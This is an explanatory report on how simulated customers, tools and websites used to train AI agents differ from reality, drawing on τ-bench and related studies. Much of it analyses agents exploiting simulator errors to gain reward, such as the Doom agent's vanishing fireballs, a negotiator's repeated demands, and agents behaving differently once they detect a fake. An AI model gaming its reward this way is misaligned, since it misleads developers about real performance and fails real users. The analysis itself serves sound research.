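# Fidelity of simulated users, tools and services in agent training environments

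## What is simulated when agents are trained, and why?

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that works over many steps, sending messages, calling software tools and using the results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, book travel and operate websites, and they do much of the training in simulation. A second language model plays the customer, a small program stands in for the airline's booking system, and a copy of a shopping site replaces the real one. These stand-ins make large-scale training possible, and they also shape what the agent learns, because it learns from their responses.

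### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with: the user, the tools, the services and their stored data. At each step the agent has a history *h* of the interaction so far and picks an action *a*, such as a message to the user or a call to a tool. Its *policy*, π(*a* | *h*), gives the probability of each possible action given the history. In a language model, the weights determine the policy, and these are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the final score. That score is the *reward*, which is often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

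Training repeats a loop in which the agent attempts a task, the environment responds to each action, a scoring program assigns a reward, and an update to the weights makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more probable. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same task and favours the actions from those that scored above the group's average. Because only the reward determines which actions are favoured, a careless step that keeps appearing in successful attempts becomes more frequent along with the useful ones, even if the developer did not intend it.

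### One episode of τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed *τ-bench* as a test of customer-service agents, and later work has often reused the design. It also produces a reward for every conversation, which is most of what reinforcement learning needs. The benchmark has two invented businesses. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 American cities. In each, the agent gets tools for looking up and changing records, plus a written policy, meaning a rulebook for staff rather than the policy that training changes.

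In one retail task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who lives in zip code 80217. It works from an instruction that the agent never sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The task is difficult because the rulebook allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, which Mei does not know.

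The conversation differs between attempts, but a successful one could go like this. Mei asks for the return and the exchange together. The agent asks who she is, then passes her name and zip code to the tool find_user_id_by_name_zip, a short Python function that looks up her user ID in the customer database. It makes further calls to look up the order, which lists the bottle at $54.04, and the prices of other pet beds and chairs. The agent explains that it can process either the return or the exchange, but not both, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Mei chooses the return and confirms it when asked. The agent then calls return_delivered_order_items with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card, and the function changes the order's status to "return requested". When Mei has nothing more to ask, the simulator sends a stop marker and the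 episode ends.

Scoring then takes two checks, each worth 0 or 1, and multiplies them:

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

The first check compares the final state of the database with the one that the correct actions would have left, and *r*_action is 1 only if they are identical. The second searches the agent's messages to Mei for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that carries out the exchange instead scores 0, and so does one that makes the right return but never mentions what the exchange would have saved. Tone, length and the order of the lookups do not affect the score. Yao and colleagues point out that a full score does not guarantee good service, since an agent could issue the return without asking Mei to confirm and still get full marks. Later audits found further faults in the tasks and the scoring.

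Everything in this episode is simulated except the agent, which is the same as it would be in a real deployment. A language model (GPT-4, in the original version) writes Mei's side of the conversation. The shop consists of a few data files and fifteen tools, all but a couple of which read or change those files. A program that GPT-4 helped write generated the shop's customers and orders, and its rules are simplified versions of real shops' rules. Much as in a real call, the model playing Mei is not shown the tool calls, the agent is not shown that model's instruction, and only the agent's tools give access to the database.

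The tools enforce some of the rules and leave others to the agent. If the agent tries to charge a card missing from the customer's profile, the function returns an error. But the airline's free baggage allowance depends on cabin class and membership level, and the agent has to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for and enter the number itself. In another airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the rulebook forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

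A successor, τ²-bench, lets the simulated customer act as well as talk. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes it as adding a telecom business where both the user and the agent can call tools. This suits technical support, where customers often have to change a setting on their own device while the agent works on the account. The simulator then has to take the right actions as well as say the right things. *T1-Bench* (2026) keeps the basic arrangement of a model-played customer, executable tools and fixed data, and extends it to tasks that run across several kinds of business.

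### What can stand in for what

A developer can simulate the user, the tools and services that the agent calls, or the website that it operates. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, treats all three as the same kind of object, one that takes the current state and an action and returns text, which may be a customer's reply, a service's response or a new page. The text can come from the real user, service or website, from code, or from a language model.

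| | The real thing | Code | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Customers or paid testers | A script that follows fixed rules | A model that plays the customer, as in τ-bench |
| Tool or service | The actual software in an isolated copy | A mock service with its own data, like the τ-bench shop | A model that makes up the response to each call |
| Website | The live site, or its software on a private server | A rebuilt site with working pages | A model that predicts the page after each click |

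Real software can run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where actions affect nobody, but people can't be copied or reset. A tester who has played the role of Mei Davis once will already know about the rule on returns the next time.

Language models now write much of the code in the middle column, which makes it easy to confuse with the last one. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by what computes each change of state. If a model writes the code for a mock shop and has no further role, the finished program computes each change. It can give the same answer to the same call every time, and a developer can read the code to see why. If the model itself composes every response, a prompt may be enough to set up a new tool in minutes, but free text does little to keep the responses consistent, and an order that the agent cancelled early on may appear as active ten steps later.

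Simulating users, tools and services involves a trade-off between realism and cost. WebWorld gathered 1.06 million rollouts from real websites to train a model of how pages respond. Simia started from a handful of example rollouts and used a language model to simulate the user, agent and environment together, producing more than 90,000 artificial steps without using a real system. Many environments combine language models and code. τ-bench, for example, uses a language model for the customer because free conversation matters there, and code for the shop because its records have to be consistent.

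### Why developers do not train on the real thing

The simplest reason to train agents on simulated services is that real ones block them. A New York Times report from late 2025, reprinted by The Star as *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), described start-ups that were rebuilding popular sites and selling access to AI companies. Div Garg, the founder of a small start-up called AGI, explained that training means running thousands of agents at the same time, and that "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked." AGI had made Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail after Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail. It had also copied United Airlines' site so closely that United's lawyers sent a takedown notice, and AGI then removed the logo and renamed the copy Fly Unified.

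Investors are funding companies that build these environments. AGI had raised $10 million at the time of the report. Plato, another of the copying firms, raised $16 million in October 2026 to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026). Bespoke Labs, which makes environments for training and testing agents, raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). The largest companies also build their own environments. In November 2026, Google described a sealed replica of the web for its browsing agents (Europa Press, *Google crea un internet aislado y realista*, 2026). When an agent requests YouTube, the system intercepts the request and serves a synthetic site from a local machine, with a security certificate that the browser accepts as valid.

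Users are simulated because working with real people is slow and expensive. In 2024 a τ-bench retail conversation cost Yao and colleagues $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. At that price ten thousand simulated customers cost $2,300, and they can all talk at once, at any hour. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, argue that reliance on human interaction data has become a bottleneck for AI development because such data are slow and expensive to collect. They add that real data are sometimes scarce or too sensitive to use. Simulating an invented customer such as Mei Davis avoids exposing the names, addresses and complaints in a shop's real conversations.

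Trial and error also requires resetting the environment after each attempt. Mei's order allows one return, so after one successful attempt on a live system, the agent could not practise on that order again. τ-bench resets its database by reloading a data file. The database responds identically to identical calls, and any variation comes from the two language models, so a developer can learn how reliable the agent is by running the same task many times. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^*k*, the chance that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the attempts. GPT-4o, the best model they tried in 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Resets matter just as much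 for GRPO, because its comparison between attempts makes sense only if they all started from the same state.

Simulation also prevents harm. An agent has to make mistakes to learn, and on live systems some of those mistakes would be unwanted purchases or permanently deleted files. Europa Press reports that Google's replica prevents accidental purchases and data deletion, among other accidents. The replica also lets Google run thousands of security tests a day, including attacks that hide malicious instructions in a web page.

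Simulation is also convenient because the designer knows the right answer. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and repeatedly revised each customer's instruction until only one final database state could count as correct. When a real customer makes a vague request, there is no such reference to score the agent against.

### Fidelity

A simulator's *fidelity* is how closely its responses match those the real user or service would give to the same actions. Suppose *P*_real(*o* | *h*, *a*) is the probability that the real user or service gives response *o* when the agent takes action *a* after history *h*, and *P*_sim(*o* | *h*, *a*) is the same probability for the simulator. Fidelity is high when the two are close. Whether a system that learns to use a replica of United's site can also use the real one, as the New York Times report assumes, depends on the replica's fidelity. Roboticists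 faced the same problem when they moved controllers from simulated to physical robots, and they call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

This definition does not concern appearance. A screenshot of a shop looks exactly like the shop but does not respond to anything an agent does. Google uses three programs to build replica sites that do respond: one specifies what each site must do, such as keep a shopping cart from page to page or filter a list, a second writes the working code, and a third looks for errors. Appearance still matters somewhat, because an agent that detects a fake, for instance from a static page with dead buttons, sometimes behaves differently from then on. However, the τ-bench shop has no pages, only functions and records, and an agent can still learn from it how returns work, provided that real returns work that way.

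The same distinction applies to simulated users. A language model can easily write messages that sound like a customer, but its fidelity depends on whether it volunteers an order number, loses patience or accepts a wrong answer as often as a real customer would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found clear differences in this behaviour when real people took over the customer's part in τ-bench.

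Balog and Zhai argue that a simulator can be useful without being perfect, and that a perfect simulated user would be about as hard to build as human-level AI. That seems right, so the question is which errors matter. A wrong shade of blue on Fly Unified is probably harmless, but a simplified shop policy may not be. Yao and colleagues allowed only one return or exchange per order, partly to keep the tasks and tools simple, so an agent in their simulated shop earns its reward by refusing Mei's second request. If a real shop allowed both requests, an agent that had learned to refuse the second would turn away a customer it could have served.

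## Why do agents find the errors in a simulator?

Every simulator gets some responses wrong, as the shop rule that teaches an agent to refuse Mei's second request does. Training treats these responses the same as correct ones. *Simulator exploitation* means gaining reward through behaviour that works only because the simulator differs from reality. The agent need not intend to cheat, and the behaviour can develop from an error too rare for the developer to have noticed before training.

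### How small errors add up over a task

In reinforcement learning, an environment's *transition function* gives the probability of each response after each action. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the transition function for an assistant in conversation, because what the assistant sees next depends on how the user reacts. With tools and services included, the simulation's transition function is *P*_sim(*o* | *h*, *a*) from the definition of fidelity, and reality's is *P*_real(*o* | *h*, *a*).

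Suppose that, for every history and action, the total variation distance between *P*_real and *P*_sim is at most *e*. This distance is half the sum of |*P*_real − *P*_sim| over all possible responses. Under this bound, we can draw a real and a simulated response as a pair, each from its own distribution, so that the two differ with probability at most *e*.

Now run the same agent in both worlds at once, drawing the responses in such pairs. Both runs start from the same history, so the agent can take the same action in each, and the two responses agree with probability at least 1 − *e*. If they agree, the histories are still identical and the same reasoning applies to the next step. After *H* steps the two runs are therefore identical with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*H*. For a task scored 0 or 1 at the end, identical runs get identical scores, so any gap between the success rates *S* has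 to come from the runs that diverged:

|*S*_sim − *S*_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*

If a simulator errs on at most 1% of its responses (*e* = 1%) and an episode contains 30 responses (*H* = 30), the chance that an episode is free of errors could be as low as (1 − *e*)^*H*, or about 0.74. The simulator could therefore misstate the success rate by about 26 percentage points.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Adding up the errors gives a bound of 30 points here, but a meaningless 200 points for a task of 200 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked the overlap between the two worlds, as above, which gives 87 points at 200 steps. They also used a pair of very simple worlds to prove that no tighter bound is possible. A similar pair here is a shop that never fails in simulation but in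 reality loses the session for good at 1% of steps. An otherwise perfect agent succeeds 100% of the time in simulation and 74% in reality. Since better analysis cannot shrink the gap, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how developers train simulators.

The bound applies to one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that an agent trained to be the best possible in the simulator can fall short of the best possible agent in the real environment by up to twice the bound, a gap of 52 points in this example. But the bound is often pessimistic, because some differences don't affect the outcome. Two customers may confirm a return in different words and get the same result. In conversation, *e* is useful only if it counts differences in meaning, since almost every simulated message differs in exact wording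 from what a real customer would write.

### Why a small average error is no protection

The guarantee holds only if *e* limits the error after every history and action the agent can reach, including those nobody has tried. A developer can usually measure only the average error over recorded attempts. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that uses an average error, but the average is taken over the situations and actions that the policy itself visits. An average measured on the untrained agent's attempts therefore supports a guarantee only for the untrained agent. Training then moves the agent towards the actions that earn the most reward, and some of those actions earn it through an error in the simulator.

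Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the agent has two strategies. The honest one succeeds 70% of the time, both in simulation and with real customers. The other exploits an error in the simulator by asking the customer for every detail in one very long opening message. Simulated customers nearly always supply everything, but most real customers give up, so the exploit succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 20% in reality. Before training, the agent uses the exploit in 1% of attempts.

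At that stage the error is very hard to detect. The agent succeeds in 70.25% of simulated attempts and 69.5% of real ones, and a developer would need about 30,000 attempts in each setting to distinguish this gap from chance. Checking individual responses would also help little. If a single unrealistic reply accounts for the exploit's 75-point gap, only about one response in 4,000 is wrong across all attempts (1% × 75% ÷ 30).

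Many training methods limit how far the agent can move from its starting policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a number *b* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones. Let *q*₀ = 1% be the exploit's share of attempts before training and *q* its share afterwards. If the choice of strategy is the agent's only decision, training maximises

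0.95*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*) − *b*[*q* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *q*₀/(1 − *q*₀) × exp(0.25/*b*)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(reward difference / *b*). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general rule for any number of options, which multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(reward / *b*) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The formula does not include the exploit's real success rate.

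With *b* = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 3 to 2.

| Penalty *b* | Odds multiplied by | Exploit's share | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 12 | 11% | 73% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 148 | 60% | 85% | 40% |
| 0.025 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 95% | 20% |

At *b* = 0.05, a developer watching the simulator sees success rise from about 70% to 85% while real success falls from about 70% to 40%. A stronger penalty limits that fall, but it would limit a real improvement of the same size just as much.

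Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, proved a related result about models trained on problems with checkable answers. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to *b*, that strategy gets nearly all the probability. They were studying the loss of useful variety in mathematical reasoning, but the theorem also holds when the best-scoring strategy is an exploit. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every strategy the agent started with at a probability above zero. That probability can still be very small. In the last row of the table, the agent uses the honest strategy in fewer than one attempt in 200.

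Errors that cancel out on average are no safer. Suppose 100 strategies each actually succeed 70% of the time, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The strategy with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 82% of the time on average, because picking the highest estimate tends to pick a strategy that the simulator overrates. Roboticists call this effect simulation optimization bias, and *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to explain why simulators systematically overestimate how well a policy will do on a physical robot.

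A simulator that got success rates wrong would still be good enough if it ranked policies correctly, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that even this is hard to achieve. The paper defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the opposite is true in reality, as with the exploit and the honest strategy. If the set of possible policies is rich enough, any simulator whose ranking differs at all from the real one will reverse some pair, except in degenerate cases where every policy scores the same. The theorem does not establish how large the reversal is or whether training would ever reach it, so it does not show that every simulator is useless. The risk is also lower for short tasks. If *e* is at most 1% everywhere and a task has up to 13 steps, the bound above guarantees that a policy with a 25-point lead in simulation is also ahead in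 reality.

### Errors that flatter and errors that hinder

The errors in these examples make a task easier than it really is. A simulator can also have errors that make a good approach fail. During training, the agent learns to exploit the first kind of error, because doing so earns reward, and to avoid the second.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, produced both kinds by changing one setting. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, using a neural network that had learned to imitate the game from 10,000 recordings of random play. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, and a temperature setting controlled how random the imitation was. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired. The agent averaged 2,086 steps in the imitation and 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random (210). At other settings,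 some agents learned to move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Raising the temperature to 1.15 made such tricks harder to find. It also made the imitation harder than the real game, because fireballs moved erratically and the agent sometimes died for no reason. The agent averaged 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. At 1.30, the imitation was so difficult that the agent learned less, and its score in the real game dropped to 753.

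So a simulator that is somewhat too hard can be better for training than one that is too easy. But hindering errors can also make an agent abandon a better strategy without the developer noticing. Suppose the honest strategy succeeds 70% of the time in both reality and simulation, while an alternative succeeds 90% of the time in reality but only 50% in simulation, because a mock service rejects a request that the real one accepts. The agent starts out using the alternative in 10% of attempts. With *b* = 0.05, training multiplies its odds by exp(−0.2/0.05), about 0.018, and its share falls to 0.2%. The trained agent then succeeds about 70% of the time in both reality and simulation. A developer who compares the two rates finds that they match and sees no sign that 90% was possible.

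Errors that make an action look better than it is tend to come to light after release, when the agent keeps doing something that fails with real customers. Errors that make an action look worse than it is can survive even if the developer keeps correcting the simulator with real data. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) notes that when nobody tries an action, a model fitted separately to each situation and action keeps the simulator's original estimate for it. If that estimate is too low, the agent avoids the action and so doesn't produce the data that would correct it.

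### Dialogue systems, negotiators and shoppers before 2020

Researchers saw dialogue strategies exploit simulated users long before language-model agents existed. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, built three simulated users from 697 real conversations with flight-booking systems. The simplest, a bigram model, chose its reply based only on the system's last turn. The most elaborate also had a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction. The team trained a booking strategy against each simulated user, awarding points for filling in and confirming four details of the flight and deducting points for every turn.

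The strategy trained with the bigram user scored 129.9 on that simulator, against 108.2 for the best hand-written system, but 62.9 on the most elaborate simulator. It had learned to state what it had understood and wait for a reply, without asking anything. The bigram user usually answered, but the most elaborate one, like many people, often added nothing. Strategies trained with the two better simulators did well on all three.

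Switching simulators did not reveal every error. All the learned strategies opened by asking for all four details at once, whereas the hand-written systems typically asked for between 24% and 43% of the missing details at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to misunderstand a request for all four or hang up, but none of their simulators behaved that way. Testing on a different simulator can expose an error only if the two simulators differ on that point.

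Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, tested their agents on people. They collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them, and trained a model to imitate the negotiators. A copy of this model then practised against a fixed version of itself. Its reward was the number of points it earned in the final deal, or zero if there was no deal.

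Practice raised the agent's average score against the simulated partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The agent had learned to repeat the same demand in different words. The simulated partner tended to give in, but people often ended the negotiation without a deal. The paper presents reinforcement learning as a success, and the agent's score against people rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4, if failed negotiations are left out. But the reward counted a failed negotiation as zero, and by that measure practice made the agent worse with people. Suh and colleagues' 2026 study found a milder version of this problem, in which an assistant improved with its simulated user but not with real users.

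Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, described the problem in a commercial system. They trained simulated shoppers on about 400 million records from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and used them to train a policy for ranking search results. They noticed that the simulated shoppers behaved most like real ones when the new policy was similar to the one that had produced the records. A powerful learning algorithm moved the new policy away from the original, and it then did well in simulation but poorly on the real site.

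To counter this, they reduced the reward for ranking decisions more extreme than most of those in the records, which has a similar effect to the KL penalty. On the real site, the policy trained this way consistently sold more than the one trained without the constraint. Shoppers bought something on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies learned directly from the records, so training on an imperfect simulator was still worthwhile. However, keeping a policy closer to past behaviour makes the simulator more accurate but leaves less room for improvement.

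## How much do simulated users differ from real people?

To find where a simulated customer goes wrong, researchers have to give real people the same tasks with the same agent. Zhou and colleagues did this for all 165 tasks in τ-bench. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Participants read the customer instruction that the simulator normally gets, played that customer in a chat window and then filled in a survey. Three groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The team also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases.

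### How people and simulators talk

In one retail task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number, the human participant playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, so the participant tried a user ID, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the name and zip code in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. In its next message it confirmed the item, the order and the refund method, and thanked the agent. GPT-4o took three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

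Zhou and colleagues measured such differences in four dimensions. Communication style covers the length, politeness and variety of messages. Information pattern is how much the customer discloses at once, and how early. Clarification covers hedging, questions and pushback such as "are you sure?". Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each dimension combines several simple counts. If a count is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score is

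100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

The score is 100 when simulated and real users do something at the same rate, and it approaches 0 as their rates move apart. GPT-4o used words like "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, while people did so in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score below 7.

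| Dimension | One of its counts | People | A simulator | Score, people against people | Score, best simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Information pattern | IDs, emails and similar, per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) | 97.9 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 88.0 | 83.1 |
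| Error reaction | Turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 93.5 | 88.1 |

A different model comes closest to people in each row, and the gap is by far the largest for style. The last row is the least reliable because the program looks for words such as "instead" in every turn, even when the agent hasn't just made a mistake. A customer may well use that word to ask for an ordinary exchange.

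The User-Sim Index adds two more components. One is the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the absolute gap between the two success rates in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. The other component, Eval, is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the scale. With D1 to D4 for the four dimensions, the index is

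USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 scored only 59.2, although it is a stronger model than several that ranked above it. More capable models simulated customers better within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

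The index weights its six parts equally, so the overall score can hide how well a simulator does on the part a developer needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.9 overall, but its calibration error was 0.086, almost as low as the 0.081 between groups of people. It might therefore be good enough for estimating how often an agent succeeds but still a poor choice for teaching an agent how customers talk.

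Most general-purpose simulators also inflated the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customer volunteers what the agent needs, goes along with its errors and rarely gets angry. With the four specially trained models as simulators, the agent succeeded less often than with people. The team attributes this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, since they did not behave more like people on the other measures. A low success rate therefore does not show that a simulator is realistically demanding.

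### What people thought of the agent

The survey asked participants, among other things, whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for task success.

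Participants' opinions were also only weakly related to τ-bench's reward. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Cramér's V was 0.168, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

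These figures show that an agent trained on this reward alone gets almost no information about the qualities that people rated. They don't prove that the database check is wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may be satisfied with an agent that promises a refund but sends it to the wrong card. Some of τ-bench's reference answers are also faulty.

### Success rates across simulators and groups of people

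Two months earlier, in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had compared simulated customers with people in four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of almost 9 points is as large as many of the differences between agents that a benchmark is supposed to detect. The team could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had benefited from seeing the tasks in its training data.

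For the human comparison, the team chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the number of times the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, so the average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The gaps at individual levels were much larger, averaging 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

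Chance explains part of the first difference. If we assume beforehand that all success rates are equally likely, a task that failed in all five attempts has an expected success rate of 1 in 7, or 14%. The same calculation lowers an observed 60% only to 57%, so chance is a poor explanation for the second difference.

Success rates also varied between groups of customers. Among American participants, the rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between simulated and real customers was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for SAE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though the older AAVE group had only 22 people. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates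 of 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. An agent that practises only with the standard simulated customer is likely to get little experience with the speakers it already serves worst.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training simulators from human conversations, reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on τ-bench 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three frontier models as the customer. Two small Qwen models without special training as users made the tasks too hard, and the agent's success rate fell to about 48%. The 63.6% figure for people is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the gap of about 20 points arises because GPT-5.5 is a better agent.

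### Variety

A simulator can match the average behaviour of real users while having none of their variety. If half of customers write one word and half write a paragraph, a simulator that always writes half a paragraph gets the average length about right but doesn't write like any of them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore compared whole distributions of behaviour in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*.

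The study used 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. A language model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals, all talking to the same assistant. Another model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation under six headings, including requests, background information and style. The team converted these descriptions to vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

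A simulator can fail to produce behaviour that real users show, or produce behaviour that they don't. Let *P*(*c*) be the share of real conversations in cluster *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *P*(*c*) log[*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*)] over all clusters, is large when real behaviour is missing from the simulation. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives the backward divergence, which is large when the simulator produces behaviour that real users don't show. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reflects both kinds of error, and is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

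The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of real users with similar coding goals was 0.028, compared with 0.246 between real users and the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap was wider on writing tasks, at 0.020 between real users and 0.466 for the same model. A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected proposed solutions and asked for alternatives about as often as people did. It largely failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users who give orders, and it invented users who say hello and goodbye and thank profusely.

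Mehri and colleagues also compared the simulators with one another and found a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons. Success with a second simulator is weak evidence when the two behave much alike. Mixing simulators helped a little when they were different enough. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226.

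### Instructions to behave like a difficult customer

One remedy is to describe a less agreeable person in the simulator's instruction, as τ-bench does to some extent when it makes Mei Davis sad and very brief. But Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that models exaggerate such descriptions, an effect they call Directive Amplification. A model told to play an angry or upset customer may add stage directions such as "sniffling" or make many neatly organised demands, which real people don't do. The same description also produces very different behaviour in different models.

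Even a short description of the simulated customer's behaviour can change an agent's score considerably. When Zhu and colleagues removed these descriptions and left only the task, the agent's success on retail tasks rose from 60.5% to 77.2% with GPT-4o as the customer. Across six simulators, the average rose from 61.4% to 68.4% on retail tasks but barely changed on airline tasks.

Their alternative is to copy individual real users. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, each with up to 15 instructions about how a particular person writes and, where possible, quotations showing how strongly to apply them. One instruction is to use "hmm" to show hesitation, with the person's own messages as examples. GPT-4o then judged whether simulated and real conversations matched in five respects. Profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. About three-quarters of the matches without profiles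 were in technical knowledge, where the rate was already 93%. In the other four respects, which concern manner and pacing, the rate rose from 6–8% to 26–39%, so even with a profile the simulator usually failed to match the person it was copying.

On τ-bench, adding these profiles to the bare tasks lowered the agent's success by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The change on retail tasks varied by simulator, from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 5.7.

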